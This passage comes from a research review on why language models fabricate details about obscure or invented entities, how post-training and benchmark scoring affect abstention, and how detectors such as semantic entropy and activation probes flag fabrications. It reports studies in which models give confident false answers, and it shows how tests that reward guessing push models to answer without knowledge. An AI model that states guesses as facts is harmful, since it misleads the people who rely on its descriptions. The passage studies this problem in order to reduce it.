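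The direction may partly reflect how made-up names sound, because the researchers built the test questions the same way as the original pairs. Still, a model can have a signal for unfamiliar names and answer by default if that signal is usually too weak to stop the answer.

### How post-training could set the default

Pretraining rarely teaches a model to abstain, so whether it does so by default probably depends on post-training. If post-training includes many examples of declining to answer questions about unfamiliar things, the model can learn to abstain in response to a signal it already has. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, yet the directions controlled abstention in the chat version, which suggests that post-training reused them. If the examples are mostly about recent events, the model may instead learn to abstain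 when it reads a recent date and guess otherwise.

Differences between models fit this explanation. During post-training for Llama 3, Meta found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse to answer them. In Kazei's test on PopQA, a set of short questions about Wikidata entities, many of them little known, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 62.9% of the questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B.

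Kazei found no stage comparable to Meta's in the published reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemma 2, which mentions training data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals, so Gemma's developers did train it to abstain.

Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude as models that abstain by default. Ferrando and colleagues did not claim this about Gemma 2, and their unmodified Gemma 2 2B still answered many of the questions about unknown entities. Abstaining by default and answering by default may be two ends of a range.

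The explanation needs a more direct test, because Llama and Qwen differ in much more than their training on refusals. A better experiment would compare two versions of one base model that differ only in that training. Kazei's models also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

### Why guessing pays

Even a developer who wants a model to abstain may accidentally reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess's expected score therefore equals its probability of being right, which is never below the zero for abstaining. A blind guess at a café's closing day would score 1/7, or about 0.14, on average.

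Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both have learned the answers to the same 60. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, gets 10 right and scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising abstention. One way is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of a guess is:

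p − k(1 − p)

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. In the example above, the cautious model would still score 60, but the guessing model would drop to 60 + 10 − 90 = −20.

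The researchers argue that adding a few tests for hallucination would not be enough, because developers would still compete on many other tests that reward guessing. This argument is plausible, but it does not measure how much guessing these incentives cause.

Asking a model to be careful may not work either. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

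A penalty for errors also helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Post-training can make those estimates worse.

### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and the rest from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. They defined a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 95%.

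The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. The post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Post-trained models were also confident more often when they were right, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a useful comparison. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share of confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
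|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

A calibrated model should be wrong in at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. All five base models met this standard, but none of the post-trained versions did. On PopQA, the confident errors were most common for entities with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question the model had confidently answered wrong, it kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

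The chat format might have caused the increase, so Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights are the main cause, but their counts do not clearly support this. Dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The counts for some models also differ between the two comparisons. For example, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise 35-fold in one and tenfold in the other. Confident errors increased after post-training in every comparison, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

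Part of the cause may be preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always puts some pressure on the model to increase Δ, even if the model has no information that supports either answer. Raters also tend to prefer assertive answers.

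Huang and colleagues tried capping Δ, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. This cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by only 2.4% after one pass through the training data, but by 35% after eight, from 2,409 to 1,559. When they ran DPO on Qwen3-8B, the runaway growth did not appear, although that model had the largest increase in the main comparison. Preference training without a cap on Δ is therefore at most part of the explanation.

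These results are consistent with the findings about Claude, because post-training can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar names or make it more certain of its guesses, depending on the examples used. Instructions in the prompt did little to reduce this certainty. When Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by 5.6%, but it kept only 65% of its correct answers.

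### Answers a model can decode but does not give

A model sometimes gives a false answer even though its activations contain a trace of the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model failed, they converted its middle-layer vectors into token scores, using the step that normally produces the output from the last layer. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces when the question asked where someone was born.

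The right answer was readable by this method in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. Two other methods gave 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. A control trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, roughly the rate expected by chance with nine candidates. However, all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so it is hard to say how common these cases are.

The researchers then edited the model's final vector to give the right answer as much support as correct answers typically had. Across the eight models, this made the right first token the model's top choice in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. The complete answer was right in only 30% to 38% of failures. These figures do not show that the model had the fact, because the researchers needed the right answer to make the edit. The edit also worked no better when the answer was readable.

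Stronger evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied the vector that enters roughly the last quarter of the layers from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the vector came from a different question. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of attempts, but the difference is large. The result fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models store many facts they cannot recall on request. A model that learned from a review that the café closes on Mondays might therefore write "Tuesdays" in response to one prompt and "Mondays" in response to another.

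## Error rates for well-known, obscure and invented entities

Most studies of text longer than a quiz answer score each claim separately, because a paragraph can mix true and false claims. A paragraph about a café, for example, may contain ten claims, six of them true. Marking the whole paragraph wrong for any false claim would give a paragraph with one error the same score as a complete invention.

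### Scoring a description claim by claim

The usual method is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check short biographies. First, a language model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each make sense alone. A program then searches a reference source, often Wikipedia, for the passages most relevant to each claim. Finally, a language model decides whether those passages support the claim. The score is called factual precision:

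factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The invented paragraph about the hypothetical café might split into five claims: the café has an upstairs room, it has sofas, regulars order the baked cheesecake, prices are slightly high, and it closes on Mondays. If the reference were a map listing with the café's seating, menu, prices and opening hours, it might support only the Monday closing. Factual precision would then be 1/5, or 0.2. The Monday closing raises the score even though the model guessed it, so factual precision does not detect fabrications that happen to be true.

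The checker can also count true claims as errors, because "not supported" means only that it found no evidence. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-5 sentence about Tropical Storm Edouard. The sentence made four claims: the storm brought gusty winds, heavy rainfall and localised flooding, and it never reached hurricane strength. With only the storm's own Wikipedia page as evidence, the checker supported one claim, for a score of 0.25. With pages from a Wikipedia search added, it supported three, for a score of 0.75. It confirmed the claim about hurricane strength only when it was also given pages that link to the storm's article. This is a bigger problem for obscure entities, since their reference pages are usually short.

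Vague text also scores well, since a statement such as "the river supports local wildlife" is true of nearly every river. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, warn that trivially true claims can inflate factual precision, and their results show that abstention can distort it as well. They took 7,919 names from real conversations between users and chatbots, asked 15 models for a paragraph about each, and checked the claims against web pages. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest factual precision, 93.4%, but it abstained on 27% of the names, and abstentions don't count toward that score. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ranked highest on a stricter score, which gives a description one point if every claim is supported and zero otherwise. However, the stricter score gives an abstention no more credit than a false answer.

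About half of the names in *WildHallucinations* had no Wikipedia page. All eight models that Zhao and colleagues compared had lower strict scores on these names than on names with a page. The researchers dropped names for which they found no usable web pages, so the most obscure entities are missing from the set.

### Counting errors and abstentions separately

Questions with short answers are easier to score. PopQA, which Alex Mallen and colleagues compiled, has about 14,000 such questions and lists Wikipedia page views for each entity, so researchers can compare accuracy on popular and obscure subjects.

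*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) recorded abstentions as a separate outcome. It asked models 18,171 questions based on databases of films, books, academic research and general knowledge, and told them to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. It ranked the entities by popularity and divided the ranking into three bands, each with a third of the total popularity. Popularity is so concentrated that more than 99.9% of film titles fell into the least popular band. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

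| Model | Popularity band | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Most popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Least popular | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | Most popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
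| Llama 2 70B | Least popular | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities than about popular ones, but only because it abstained on nearly two thirds of the questions. When it answered, it was wrong more often. Llama 2 abstained at almost the same rate in every band, so its wrong answers increased with obscurity. A model cannot abstain in a simulation that requires it to appraise every café, so the last column is a better guide there than the count of wrong answers. Even that column is probably too optimistic, because the model would also have to answer the questions it skipped.

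Some later models abstained much less. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) rewrites yes-or-no questions about famous entities to be about obscure ones. For example, a question about taking a taxi from Tokyo to the Metropolitan Museum of Art became one about the home town of Victor Povzner, a little-known diver, and the Jamjuree Art Gallery in Thailand. OpenAI's o1 answered 88% of the original questions correctly and 67% of the rewritten ones, while GPT-4o fell from 83% to 64%. Both models attempted 97% of the rewritten questions. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so many of the correct answers may have been guesses. Some of the rewritten questions also needed an extra step of reasoning, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

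### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues measured the effect of popularity on full descriptions. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They used English Wikipedia page views in 2024 to sort the entities into three bands, each with a third of the views for its type. For rivers, the Rio Grande is in the top band, the Grand River in Michigan in the middle and the Pequonnock River in the bottom. A third of the page views for rivers went to 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with an English Wikipedia page. Most entities in RiDiC, including 719 of the rivers, come from the bottom band.

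GPT-5, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B described every entity in English. Llama 3.1 8B then split each of these descriptions into claims, typically 25 to 34, and checked them. The table gives factual precision with the entity's own Wikipedia page as evidence, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Type | Model | Popular | Middle | Obscure | Popular score ÷ obscure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
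| Rivers | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| Rivers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Disasters | Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Disasters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| Cars | Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Cars | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
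| Cars | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. The two smaller models scored roughly twice as high on popular entities as on obscure ones.

The models wrote almost as much about obscure entities as about popular ones. GPT-5 made about 30 claims about a popular river and 27 about an obscure one. Given the scores above, roughly 8 claims about the popular river and 14 about the obscure one were unsupported. Descriptions of obscure rivers and disasters also used a narrower range of words, as one would expect if the models were falling back on stock details like the café's sofas. For cars, the range was almost the same whether the entity was popular or obscure.

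Thin evidence about obscure entities explains part of the gap between their scores and those of popular ones. When Braslavski and colleagues gave the checker Wikipedia search results as well, GPT-5's score on obscure rivers rose from 0.50 to 0.53, and its score on popular rivers fell from 0.74 to 0.66. The score on popular rivers probably fell because the checker received only five paragraphs per claim, so less useful paragraphs displaced better ones. The gap became smaller but remained for every model and entity type.

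The researchers also compared the river lengths in the descriptions with Wikidata, a check that does not require a language model to judge the claims. Llama's average error was 7% for popular rivers and 63% for obscure ones, and Qwen's was 3% and 80%. GPT-5's rose only from 10% to 17%. GPT-5 also gave lengths for fewer obscure rivers than Qwen did (420 compared with 507), so some of its accuracy may come from leaving out numbers. Wikidata also has errors, and at the time it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia gave 156 miles.

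In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 0.45 to 0.50 on popular entities and 0.35 to 0.40 on obscure ones. These lower scores are hard to interpret because Chinese Wikipedia has less text to check against and the Chinese checker seems too strict. On a set of translated claims, the checker gave an average score of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from human judges.

All these results are for entities with reasonably full Wikipedia articles, because the researchers excluded articles that were very short or that editors had marked as incomplete. Only about 4% of the rivers in Wikidata have an English article that meets that standard. The Pequonnock River is therefore much better documented than most rivers, and far better documented than a café with six reviews.

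### Names that refer to nothing

Thin evidence matters less for invented names, because there are no true details for a checker to miss. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on 62,411 names and terms that do not exist. They made terms by joining pieces of real words and putting the result into a real phrase. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made event names by attaching a rarer word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every name that appeared in the Dolma corpus, which has 2.3 trillion tokens. A few of the remaining names may still be real, especially any coined after 2023.

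Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what its name meant. Averaged over all question types, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen2.5 7B at 9.1% and Mistral 7B at 33.9%.

Jung and Gonen tested more models on smaller subsets. The table gives the rate of hallucinated answers for a subset of invented entities, such as events, places and creative works.

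| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
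| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely confirmed that an invented entity existed, but it answered 80.4% of the time when a question assumed the entity existed by asking where it was. An appraisal prompt also assumes that the café exists, because it states that a resident has just visited it.

Larger models did not hallucinate less, and the biggest Llama and Qwen models gave more hallucinated answers than some much smaller ones. The hallucination rate rose sharply from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, which fits the idea that a model's default behavior depends on post-training.

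Jung and Gonen count every answer that is not an abstention as a hallucination, which can overcount or undercount hallucinations. For example, one of their invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading, but it counts as a hallucination if the model states it as a definition. This may have raised the rate for questions about meaning. The researchers also read 64 abstentions, none of which count as hallucinations under this rule, and found that 11 contained false or invented claims about related subjects.

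These results apply to real cafés only if models treat rare names much like invented ones. To test this, Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented concepts with those on rare concepts (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, the rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones.

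A model that abstains on invented names therefore tends to abstain on rare ones too. But the 33.4% figure does not estimate the error rate for little-known cafés, because correlated rates can differ and some answers about rare things are correct. Some of the most cautious models, including Llama 3.1 8B, also abstained more than others on common concepts, so part of their good result may come from a general tendency to abstain.

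Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, asked 14 newer models to label encyclopedia-style descriptions of invented entities as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. On 500 English descriptions, GPT-5.4 chose "uncertain" 92.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93.2%. The published scores imply that neither model accepted any of these descriptions as genuine. On 500 Chinese descriptions, the two models chose "uncertain" 60.0% and 44.6% of the time, and accepted about 2% as genuine. The smaller GPT-5 Mini chose "uncertain" for only 6.6% of the English descriptions and labelled the rest hallucinated.

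This task was easier in one way than writing an appraisal, because an instruction to look for hallucinations gives a model reason to doubt the text, while a request for a visitor's opinion does not. The results for GPT-OSS 20B suggest that a model may be able to question whether something exists and still describe it on request.

### People, projects and news events

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested whether 36 models recognised 4,685 named entities, including people, software projects and companies. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt gave a name and a short context, such as a job and field, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity.

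A judge model gave credit for an answer if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that the tested model could not have guessed or copied from the prompt. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Lucky guesses and safe generalities count toward factual precision but not toward NameRank. However, a model can earn credit with one correct fact even if its other details are false.

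Open-source software projects scored 0.87 on average and computer science professors 0.55. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12, which means about 4 of the 36 models recognised a typical medallist. Invented people and projects scored 0.02 at most, so the judge rarely accepted a plausible fabrication.

When given unfamiliar names, some models often replied "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography. Across all the models, 43,831 of the 128,349 answers that weren't refusals (34%) contained no fact that earned credit. Some of those only repeated the context or stayed vague, so the share with fabricated details is lower, but Li and Shi do not give it.

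Li and Shi also tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and reported refusals separately. For the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia page views, typically about 2,400 in the first year, the models recognised the event 61% of the time, refused 12% of the time and made an attempt that earned no credit 27% of the time. For the most-viewed tenth, with about 3.3 million views, they recognised the event 95% of the time, refused 1% of the time and made a failed attempt 4% of the time. The models refused more often when events were obscure, but failed attempts increased about twice as much as refusals.

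Heavy use does not guarantee recognition. A website that tracked US visa appointments had a peak audience of nearly a million people but scored 0.39, while nanoGPT, a programming project with a far smaller audience, scored 0.78. Li and Shi suggest that people told each other what the visa site did without spreading its name in writing.

The leading models can usually tell a familiar name from an invented one when asked to compare the two. Li and Shi gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of entities and asked which they had more information about. In 684 comparisons between an invented entity and one the model had recognised, a model favoured the invented one only once. The prompt also allowed the answer "neither", an option a simulation's appraisal prompt may not offer.

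### Medical codes: a task where frequency hardly matters

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between rarity and fabrication. The study had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. A code counted as hallucinated if it did not exist in the catalogue's March 2025 US edition. When the models received phrases already marked, between 14% and 19% of the codes they assigned were hallucinated.

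They then counted how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries and compared this with the share of hallucinated codes. Rarer concepts had slightly more hallucinated codes, but the correlation was only −0.04, and frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation.

One likely reason is that the researchers counted how often concepts appeared in clinical notes, whereas a model learns a code from text that contains both the concept and the code. Abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCH, were among the phrases most likely to receive a hallucinated code. These tests are very common, but people who write about them seldom include the code, so few texts may contain both. In Kandpal and colleagues' quiz questions, the count that mattered was likewise the number of texts containing both the subject and the answer.

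Error rates also depend on the format of the answer. A description in words can be partly right or use a reasonable synonym, but a SNOMED CT code is a long number that has to be exactly right, and one wrong digit can make it invalid. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, and most of the malformed codes failed this check.

The definition of hallucination was also narrow, because it left out codes that exist but belong to another concept. If a model replaces a rare concept's code with that of a similar common one, the study's correlation does not include the error. The paper's figures imply that 41% to 56% of the models' codes were real but wrong, far more than the share that did not exist. These percentages are rough, because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system and used a commercial system to revise the reference answers, which they acknowledge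 favours their own product.

The researchers may have missed a relationship because they used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, apparently on raw counts. A few very common concepts can dominate such a correlation. Smith and colleagues' recall law instead uses the logarithm of frequency. Born and colleagues did find that more specific concepts led to slightly more hallucinated codes, with a correlation of 0.09, which they attribute to weaker coverage in the training text.

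Most of a café appraisal is ordinary description, so the results for rivers and people probably apply to it better than the results for medical codes. A phone number is more like a code, and a model could easily invent one for a famous restaurant as well as an obscure café.

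## Detecting fabricated details

A city simulation may produce thousands of descriptions in a single run, too many to check by hand, such as by phoning each café. Researchers have built three main kinds of automatic detector. The first kind compares several answers from the same model, the second examines the model's internal activations, and the third checks details against outside records.

Most detectors give each detail a suspicion score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect detail gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

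### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling is partly random, so a model that is guessing should give different answers when a program sends it the same prompt many times. If the model has learned that a café closes on Mondays, most of its answers should agree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect fabrications from the model's text alone, so it works even on models available only through an online interface.

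After the model writes a passage, the program has it write N more from the same prompt. A language model then judges whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If only 3 of 20 further descriptions of the café support the sentence about sofas, that sentence scores 17/20, or 0.85.

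Manakul and colleagues tested the detector on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The detector's passage scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' scores, compared with at most 0.58 for measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. The method takes a lot of computation, because checking a typical eight-sentence passage required 20 more passages and 160 judgements. With only four extra passages, the correlation was still 0.76. However, the researchers chose subjects with long Wikipedia entries to avoid very obscure ones, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a café with six reviews.

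Scoring whole sentences also makes it hard to tell which detail is doubtful when one sentence mentions both the sofas and the Monday closing. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares individual facts across the samples, and reports that flagging single facts helped correct a text more than flagging sentences did. Both methods can penalise a true detail that the other samples leave out. For example, the model may have learned from a review that the café sells curry but mention it in only a few descriptions.

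Direct questions reduce this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "Baked cheesecake" and "It's known for its baked cheesecake" would therefore count as one answer. The program then calculates how spread out the answers are:

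semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum covers all the groups. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the program estimates P(c) as the share of answers in the group with meaning c.

Suppose a program asks a model ten times what the café's speciality is. Four answers say baked cheesecake, three say curry, two say pancakes and one says coffee jelly. The entropy is:

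−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy of ten answers would be 0 if they all had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they all had different meanings. An entropy of 1.28 nats suggests that the model is guessing.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. The grouping sometimes fails. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others, the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

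To check a paragraph, Farquhar and colleagues split it into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and had the original model answer each question three more times. They tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but no extensive biographies online. The method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. These people are much better documented than the café, but this is one of the few tests of a detector on little-known subjects.

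An appraisal needs to be checked the same way, by asking about the seats, the menu and the prices, because simulated visitors' moods and tastes can differ harmlessly between samples.

### Guesses that come out the same every time

Suppose the café is called Lakeview, although there is no lake nearby. A program asks a model ten times what customers can see from the window. Nine answers say a lake and one says a garden. The entropy is:

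−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats

A threshold of 0.6 would flag the cheesecake as fabricated but miss the lake. The café's name appears in every prompt and pushes every sample towards the same guess about the lake, so the answers match even though the model has no information about the café.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They gave four models trivia and science questions, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. Low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected these errors for agreement between samples.

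They compared Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on agreement may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

A second model can help, because models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences by pooling answers from several models before calculating the entropy. If one model answers "cheesecake" five times and another answers "curry" five times, each model's answers have an entropy of 0, but the pooled answers have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

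The researchers tested many teams drawn from a pool of 15 models, using about 40 answers per question. Of the 586 teams whose members were strong and similarly capable, 92% detected errors better than their best single member with the same number of answers. The gains were modest, with a team's AUROC averaging 1.8% higher than its best member's and 5.6% higher than its middling member's. Using a team was also often cheaper, since some of the answers came from less expensive models. All the tasks were multiple-choice or mathematical, so it is unclear how well this would work on descriptions.

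Neither study tested guesses based on a name. Every model in a team would receive the name Lakeview, so pooling would probably be less effective against the imaginary lake than against an error that only one model makes.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, the vectors the model computes while processing text. Ferrando and colleagues' directions for known and unknown names suggest that these vectors contain information useful for detecting fabricated details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag such details while a model is still writing.

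The researchers first collected long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out what the researchers call entities (names, dates, quantities and citations) in each answer. It labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The training set for the main probes had about 25,000 labelled answers, including some short answers to quiz questions.

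The simplest probe calculates a probability of hallucination for every token:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's vector for the token, from a layer about 95% of the way through. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is the logistic function from the recall law. The score of a whole name or date is the highest p among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits might be wrong.

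The table gives results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of hallucinated details that each method caught at the threshold where it also flagged 10% of the supported details.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% |

LoRA adds a small number of trainable weights to the model itself. This makes the probe more accurate but can change what the model writes. A penalty during training keeps that change small. Asking the models directly whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination worked much worse on long answers, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68.

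The probes' lead over semantic entropy may be smaller than it appears in the table. Claude labelled both the training and test answers, so a probe can raise its score by reproducing Claude's mistakes. A human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

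Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their tests. A classifier trained on a model's final activations had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. They trained it on only 400 questions per dataset, and it did worse on questions from datasets it had not seen. The newer probes seem to transfer better, since they did about as well on medical prompts that were absent from their training data as on the general ones.

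A probe adds almost no computation to running a model, but it needs access to the model's activations. A developer who uses a closed model can instead run its finished text through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on other models' text, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

Probes can also use attention, which is how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measured how far each attention head's weights were from being equal and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on a set of multi-step questions, compared with 0.70 for both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on questions from the same set, while the other two methods need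 no training.

### Recall and truth

A probe can separate most correct answers from most errors without detecting truth. Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it has recalled something about the subject. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each error, they blocked the flow of attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

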